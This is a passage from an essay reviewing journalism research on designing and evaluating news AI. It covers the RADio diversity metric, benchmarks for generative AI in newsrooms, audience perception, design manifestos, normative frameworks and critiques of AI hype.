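Suppose the available articles are split 50/50 between viewpoints A and B, and a reader's list is split 80/20. The average of the two splits, M, is 65/35. The entropies are 0.934 for M, 1 for the articles and 0.722 for the list. The divergence is 0.934 − 0.5 − 0.361 = 0.073, and its square root is about 0.27. Scores range from 0, for a list that matches the articles exactly, to 1, for a list that has nothing in common with them.

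This calculation treats every place on the list as equal, but readers are much more likely to see the top items. RADio therefore usually weights each item by one divided by its rank, so the first item counts five times as much as the fifth. If a list of five has one item from viewpoint B, that item has 44% of the total weight when it comes first and 9% when it comes last. The same five articles score 0.05 with that item first and 0.40 with it last.

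### What the score leaves out

A RADio score measures distance but not direction. Suppose the earlier example is reversed, so that the available articles are split 80/20 between a majority and a minority view. Without rank weights, an evenly split list still scores 0.27, but a deliberative editor would now be pleased with it. A list that drops the minority view scores 0.33. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that the second list did more to challenge the majority, so an evaluator also has to check each view's share of the list.

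Vrijenhoek and colleagues leave the choice of democratic model to the media organization and say that RADio is not meant to supply thresholds. This division of labour is defensible, since a formula cannot determine a newspaper's purpose, but it lets a publisher choose the model after seeing which one its recommender already fits.

Words such as "low" are also imprecise. The researchers tested six recommendation methods on data from MSN News, four of them neural networks trained to predict clicks. The neural networks scored between 0.88 and 0.90 on fragmentation, and a random selection scored 0.94. The neural networks' scores are low only compared with the random selection. On a scale from 0 to 1, they mean that two readers would have very little news in common. The researchers still treat these scores as low enough to suit a public broadcaster with participatory aims.

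Labelling the articles with software involves other choices. To measure alternative voices, the program counted a person as a minority voice if it could not match the name to a Wikipedia page. This rule would count an obscure company director as a minority voice but not a famous civil rights campaigner. Vrijenhoek and colleagues call their labelling an imperfect approximation, acknowledge that they had no correct labels to check it against, and recommend that editorial teams help to evaluate it. The formula also treats all categories as equally different, so replacing one left-wing party with another counts as much as replacing it with a far-right party.

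Finally, the score describes only the articles a reader was offered. It doesn't measure whether the reader opened or understood them, or became a better-informed citizen, which was the purpose of the democratic models.

At least three papers from 2025 nonetheless use RADio or a later version of it, and Vrijenhoek published a simplified version of the code in *RADio-* to make the measures easier to apply. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) turns off the rank weights and defines alternative voices by comparing how the recommended articles and those in a reader's history frame the news, rather than by counting minority speakers. *D-RDW* (2025) ranks recommenders by how close they come to target values set in the paper. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) uses the revised version, RADio*. Scores with the same name can therefore differ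 in meaning between papers and not be comparable.

### Testing generative AI for news work

Generative AI is harder to evaluate because journalists may use the same model for different tasks, such as summarizing a report and suggesting interview questions. AI companies usually advertise their models with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In *Domain-Specific Evaluation Strategies for AI in Journalism*, Nishal, Li and Diakopoulos (2024) argued that general benchmarks overlook much of what matters to journalists. For example, a benchmark might score a summary for coherence and readability but not for whether it kept the newsworthy part.

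One proposal in this research is that newsrooms evaluate the quality of the output, the quality of people's interaction with the system, and the system's ethical alignment. To assess output, an evaluator might check a summary for timeliness or surprise. To assess interaction, they could compare a reporter's draft before and after AI feedback to see whether it gained new angles. To assess ethical alignment, they could test whether the output follows the newsroom's code of conduct and style guide. The acceptable level of error would depend on the use, because a reporter who is brainstorming can tolerate mistakes that a reader of the finished article cannot.

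This position paper included no test results, and some of the measures it suggested are weak. A large difference between two drafts could mean either that the AI added a valuable angle or that it led the reporter away from the story. The paper shares an author with Diakopoulos's essay and addresses the same need, but does not cite it.

In *Towards Real-World Validity in Generative AI Benchmarks* (2025), Li, Hagar and colleagues, again including Nishal and Diakopoulos, asked 23 people who worked in or around journalism about this question, five of them at academic institutions. The researchers were concerned with ecological validity, which a test has if it resembles the way people really use a system, and construct validity, which it has if it measures what it claims to measure.

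Before a day-long workshop, participants rated the importance of tasks and values on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers used these ratings and earlier research to select six tasks: extracting information, searching by meaning, summarizing, converting content from one form to another, background research, and fact-checking. They also selected six values: accuracy, transparency, confidence or uncertainty, accountability, objectivity or bias, and timeliness. Small groups then discussed how a system might violate a value and how to test for the violation. Independence, one of the ten values in Nishal and Diakopoulos's review, was not among the six. It would be difficult to test on a model alone because it depends on what reporters do with the model's answers.

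The participants had trouble turning a newsroom task into something measurable, matching metrics to journalistic values, and balancing the needs of different stakeholders. In response, Li and colleagues designed an evaluation "cookbook", a structure journalists can use to build tests for their own purposes, and made a prototype for extracting information. With this approach, a newspaper that wanted a model to pull names and payments out of council contracts could test it on contracts its reporters had already read. The newspaper would also have to decide whether missing a payment was worse than inventing one.

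The kind of shared criteria the essay called for therefore only partly exists. Researchers on news recommenders share a set of measures, although they adjust the definitions and choose their own targets. For AI in news production, the 2024 and 2025 papers offer common headings and a method for writing tests, but no agreed metrics or pass marks.

Newsrooms have good reason to write their own tests, since an investigative team and a sports desk need different things from a model. But writing tests takes staff, time and suitable documents, and small newspapers are short of all three. They may have to rely on a vendor's benchmarks, which Li and colleagues set out to improve on. Results are also hard to compare when every newsroom writes its own tests, so one newspaper's finding that a model is accurate enough may be of little help to another.

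## How have journalism scholars responded?

No scholar appears to have published a sustained rebuttal of Diakopoulos's essay. Diakopoulos wrote or co-wrote the works that most clearly build on it, including the 2020 and 2021 studies of news discovery tools. Other researchers have pursued similar aims without citing the essay, and some want the field to examine more closely the power and beliefs behind news technology.

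### The audience's view

The special issue included a second commentary, by Andrea Guzman, who studies how people communicate with machines. She asked researchers to pay more attention to the audience and how people perceive chatbots, recommenders and news-writing software. She cites Diakopoulos's book but not his essay, so she does not seem to have been answering him. She also cites at least eight studies of audience attitudes to automation, most about how people respond to machine-written news.

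The two proposals are compatible in principle. Readers use chatbots and recommenders, so designers need to know what readers think of them, and Diakopoulos counts audiences among those a hybrid system has to satisfy. Aitamurto and colleagues describe a project that served both aims, in which Løvlie, Waagstein and Hyldgård designed and evaluated a Scientific Evidence Indicator that helps readers judge the research behind health news.

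The proposals could still lead to different evaluations of the same work. Readers might find a machine-written court report as credible as a reporter's even though the program has confused the defendant with a witness. A study of perceptions would count that report as a success, while a check of accuracy would find a serious failure. Readers might also distrust an accurate story because it carries an AI label. A newsroom needs to measure both perceptions and accuracy, and a good score on one cannot make up for a bad score on the other.

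Felix Simon has since made a complaint similar to Guzman's. In *Should journalists use AI for writing?*, he argued that both sides of a heated debate about journalists' use of AI were missing the more interesting question of how audiences react.

### A manifesto for design

In April 2023, Aitamurto and colleagues opened a special issue of *Digital Journalism* on design with a manifesto. They cite Diakopoulos's essay as an example of work on building journalistic values into technology. Diakopoulos was one of the manifesto's three authors, so it develops his proposal but does not show that other scholars had adopted it. The issue's eight research articles are somewhat better evidence of wider interest, although they treat design broadly. One compares the look of real and fake news websites, and another is a history of early web design.

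The manifesto's authors complain that the field barely recognizes design as research. They point to a 2021 review of the methods scholars had typically used in *Digital Journalism*. Content analysis, surveys and comparative studies came top, and design methods were absent. In response, they describe four kinds of design contribution that journals should accept:

- a tool or process, with an account of why and how the researchers made it and what they learned;
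- an analysis of the intended users and what they need;
- an evaluation that tests with suitable users whether a tool works and why they adopt or reject it;
- the use of design methods, such as sketching and storyboarding, to imagine how journalism could work.

Nishal and Diakopoulos later used nearly the same categories to decide which papers belonged in their review of newsroom tools.

Aitamurto and colleagues expect the tool itself to be the hardest contribution for other scholars to accept. Social scientists usually look for findings that help build theory, and prototypes are not normally made for that purpose. The manifesto's reply is that people also gain knowledge by making things, and that theory can guide the making. This is a reasonable defence, but prototypes are difficult to peer review. Reviewers can check how a survey team drew its sample, but to judge a prototype they would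 need to know which versions the designers rejected and why. The requirement to document the process therefore matters a great deal.

The authors therefore want the journal to add design experts to its editorial board or recruit reviewers from human-computer interaction. They also suggest that researchers publish more about the design process, not only tidy finished work. They want design taught at the core of undergraduate and graduate programmes, not just in an occasional elective, with visiting lecturers from design schools and projects in which students solve a real user's problem. They offer no evidence that graduates of such courses build better newsroom tools.

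### Why these values?

Helberger, van Drunen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Normative Perspective on Journalistic AI*, cite Diakopoulos's book but not the essay. They share his belief that people can shape news technology, but they are dissatisfied with how scholars have chosen the values that should guide it. Much of the research had produced lists of values drawn from interviews with media professionals or from codes of ethics. Critics of value-sensitive design had already objected that a list does not settle how to weigh its values. Helberger and colleagues add that, without a reason the values matter, it is very hard to give a word like "diversity" a definite meaning or to judge afterwards whether a system has advanced it. This problem bears directly on Diakopoulos's call for evaluation criteria.

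They therefore want a normative framework, a reasoned account of what journalism is for. Democratic theory or human rights law could supply one, and the choice affects the design. Vermeulen, a contributor to the special issue they were introducing, starts from freedom of expression, which includes the public's right to receive information. She concludes that even a recommender that promotes diverse news should give readers some control. Marijn Sax starts from agonism, a theory that treats conflict as a productive part of democracy, and asks who has the power to define a recommender's metrics. A designer who followed Vermeulen might add a setting that lets readers reduce the diversity of their recommendations. Sax's approach would lead more naturally to a procedure for outsiders to challenge the metric.

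Helberger and colleagues admit that ideals are hard to turn into code. For example, a newspaper might want its recommender to include more marginalized voices, but articles do not normally carry labels that identify those voices. If the newspaper drew up its own list of minorities, it could encourage stereotyping and might break European rules on sensitive personal data. As a compromise, designers could include less popular voices. This would fall well short of the ideal but could still be better than ranking purely for engagement.

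Co-workers disagree about what fairness means, much as they did about trust at the two newspapers redesigning their recommenders. Journalists think of impartial reporting, computer scientists of non-discrimination, and lawyers of how a transaction distributes its benefits. Helberger and colleagues therefore conclude that responsible AI is "less about lists and more about the responsible organization of processes". Somebody has to decide whose definition the team will use, and others need a way to contest the decision.

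Smets, Hendrickx and Ballon found in interviews that news organizations seldom gave readers a say in the purpose of a recommender, beyond their click data and their reactions in user studies. Helberger and colleagues reply that recommenders and moderation systems are part of the public's communication infrastructure, so people should influence them as citizens as well as consumers. This goes further than Guzman's proposal, because a researcher can learn how audiences perceive a chatbot without giving them any power over it.

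These criticisms are compatible with design and measurement. Helberger and colleagues praise a study in which Lucien Heitz and his co-authors built a news app to test recommendations on real users. The app added articles that were popular with people of different political leanings, and users could find the result as good as recommendations optimized for accuracy. The disagreement with Diakopoulos is mostly about what designers need before they start. Still, a team can start building before it finishes its theory, because trying to build a system can also improve the theory. For example, the trouble with "marginalized voices" becomes obvious only when someone tries to write the instruction.

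### Three decisions in an algorithm

Bastian, Trilling and Makhortykh (2026), in *Incorporation of Journalistic Approaches Into Algorithm Design*, come close to the essay's aim, although they too cite only Diakopoulos's other work. Like the founders of value-sensitive design, they want developers to consider values from the start, and they divide the task into three decisions:

1. Which features of the articles and readers should the algorithm consider?
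2. How much weight should it give each feature?
3. What should it optimize for?

Since 2019, the Norwegian publisher Schibsted has used an algorithm to rank its front pages, except for the first six items, which people select. The ranking is based on clicks, subscription sales and news values that journalists assign to the stories. The weight given to each factor determines how many clicks a celebrity story needs to overtake a budget story that journalists rated highly. If the publisher optimizes only for this week's clicks, it may damage its reputation over several years. Bastian and her co-authors suggest letting journalists override a ranking when news breaks.

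The scheme suits recommenders better than generative AI. A publisher can write down a ranking formula and argue about each part of it. The Norwegian public broadcaster NRK uses an OpenAI model to summarize articles. A newsroom that does this can change the instructions it gives the model but cannot inspect the model's reasoning in the same way. The newsroom mainly decides which model to use, what to ask for and how to check the answer.

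Bastian and her co-authors recommend audits to check whether recommenders reflect journalistic values. In an audit, automated accounts imitate readers and record what the algorithm shows them. This could reveal, for example, that some readers never see a topic the newsroom considers important.

### Values outside Western newsrooms

Aitamurto and colleagues criticize their own field for studying too few places. Relatively few scholars have gained close access to news organizations, and most of them did so in North America or Western Europe. They often wrote about innovation labs and research departments, which only well-funded organizations can afford. In much of Latin America, Africa, Asia, the Middle East and Eastern Europe, journalists depend more on foreign training and on software that is open-source or made by outside companies. Bastian and her co-authors knew of interview studies on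 how journalists outside the Global North use AI tools, but none specifically on building journalistic approaches into the tools' design.

Journalists who rely on imported systems may have to adapt to someone else's idea of news. Helberger and colleagues report two cases. In Nigeria, Umejei found that the algorithm of the Chinese-run Opera News Hub tended to favour soft news over hard news, against the judgement of Nigerian journalists. Some of them devised ways to game the algorithm. In Russia, the technology company Yandex's Nirvana programme specified in detail what counted as quality content on its platform. Local scholars could describe what these journalists need but could not redesign either platform without the company's cooperation.

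Local control would raise a different problem. According to Aitamurto and colleagues, journalists in these regions often cite social harmony, unity, collectivism and respect for central authority as values that shape their work. If a designer built respect for authority into a tool for finding story leads, the tool might steer reporters away from a corrupt minister. The manifesto acknowledges that local design sometimes serves the public and sometimes strengthens governments, but it gives no rule for choosing which local values a tool should support.

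A normative framework could help, but one based on European human rights law would itself bring in a foreign standard. Bastian and her co-authors allow that truth, accountability and independence may be common to journalism everywhere, but stress that journalists interpret them differently from country to country. Their position gives designers some common ground, though it would not settle a case in which an editor sincerely believes that independence permits deference to the state.

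### How much has the field changed?

In *How journalism researchers navigate the AI hype* (2026), Zhang, Huang and Zhu examined how scholars judge their own findings and whether they recommend any action in response. They analysed 144 empirical articles on AI in editorial decisions and news distribution, drawn from the academic publications database Web of Science. They started from the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld's 1941 distinction between administrative research, which helps an institution pursue its aims, and critical research, which questions the institution's role in society. They added two more categories, advocacy and problem-solving.

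Critical research, which draws attention to bad outcomes without offering a constructive solution, dominates the sample. A third of the studies are problem-solving, meaning they address a difficulty and propose something practical. About half of all the articles recommend some intervention. If critical research is the largest category and offers no solutions, its share must be between a third and a half.

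The share of design research is probably well below a third, because an article can propose an intervention, such as training newsroom staff, without producing or testing a tool. The 2025 review of newsroom tools also suggests that the share is low, since most of the papers it excluded after a full reading made no explicit design contribution. However, Zhang and colleagues may have missed some design work, because researchers often publish it at computing conferences.

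The overall shares also do not show whether problem-solving became more common after 2019. They show that criticism without a remedy is still the most common approach in the field, but they do not measure the essay's influence.

### Critical distance

The most serious worry about a design orientation is that scholars who build for newsrooms may come to accept the industry's aims. Nobody seems to have raised this objection to the essay, but Thurman and colleagues raised a related concern in the same special issue. They wrote that research had focused more on charting new technologies than on questioning the assumptions behind the news industry's pursuit of them.

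A design project can make those assumptions harder to question because it usually starts with the question of what to build. A team might interview reporters, respect their values and test its prototype carefully without ever asking whether the newspaper would do better to hire another reporter. Helberger and colleagues warn that publishers without a clear idea of where AI does not belong are "easy prey" for companies selling technological fixes. Academic designers aren't selling products, but they also have an incentive to build because they need to win grants and finish prototypes.

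Lewis, Zamith and Bunquin (2025), in *Technological Hype and AI in Journalism*, explain how expectations can steer these choices. They want researchers to study how hype directs attention and money, even when the technology disappoints. They cite research by Nadja Schaetz and Anna Schjøtt at the Associated Press, where staff found it easier to justify a project and obtain resources when they presented it as an "AI project" within an existing AI programme. A scholar who helps design such a project might improve the software without learning that the label helped win the funding.

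Schjøtt's *Advancing a Material and Epistemological Turn in the Study of AI* also calls for a different emphasis, because her review of a decade of empirical research found that approaches from the sociology of news, though useful, could no longer deal with every aspect of AI. Drawing on critical AI studies, she proposes closer attention to AI's material side and to how it produces knowledge. Designers could use such research, but its main purpose is to understand AI rather than improve a newsroom's tools.

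Managers can also use metrics to control journalists' work, as in Petre's account of Chartbeat. Helberger and colleagues describe a project at Sweden's public radio broadcaster to sort news automatically according to its news values. The project also generated data that managers could use to measure and steer what journalists produced.

The main reply is that design can itself be critical. Aitamurto and colleagues say that a design perspective opens new ways to criticize existing arrangements and imagine better ones, and they accept a well-supported critique of someone else's design as a form of evaluation. A prototype can also support a criticism. If a team builds a recommender that gives readers more varied news without losing their interest, a publisher can no longer easily claim that it needs narrow recommendations to keep its audience.

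Diakopoulos's own work shows that a scholar can both work with newsrooms and criticize the industry. With Dodds, Mine, Guzman and Helberger, he wrote *AI Hype in Journalism* (2026), which traces the hype to journalism's own norms, labour politics and the rhetoric of technology companies. But scholars who criticize the industry may still depend on a newsroom's goodwill for their next article.

In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Q&A with Nadja Schaetz*, Schaetz said that two of the Associated Press's senior AI product managers had approached the researchers who studied the agency. She was grateful, because not every newsroom would open its internal processes to outsiders at such an uncertain time. The researchers still made an awkward finding about how staff used the AI label, which they might have missed without that access. But news organizations that refuse access may have worse problems,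 since those that invite researchers in are probably more confident about what the researchers will find.

Scholars can also help change news technology without designing it. Lewis and colleagues describe how journalists' unions have used collective bargaining to demand transparency and limit automation, while Helberger and colleagues look to law and public funding to reduce publishers' dependence on technology companies. Zhang and colleagues found that researchers' recommendations mostly concerned individual news workers, their organizations and relations between organizations. The articles they reviewed paid little attention to tensions with platforms, governments and markets, which a better interface would do little to resolve.
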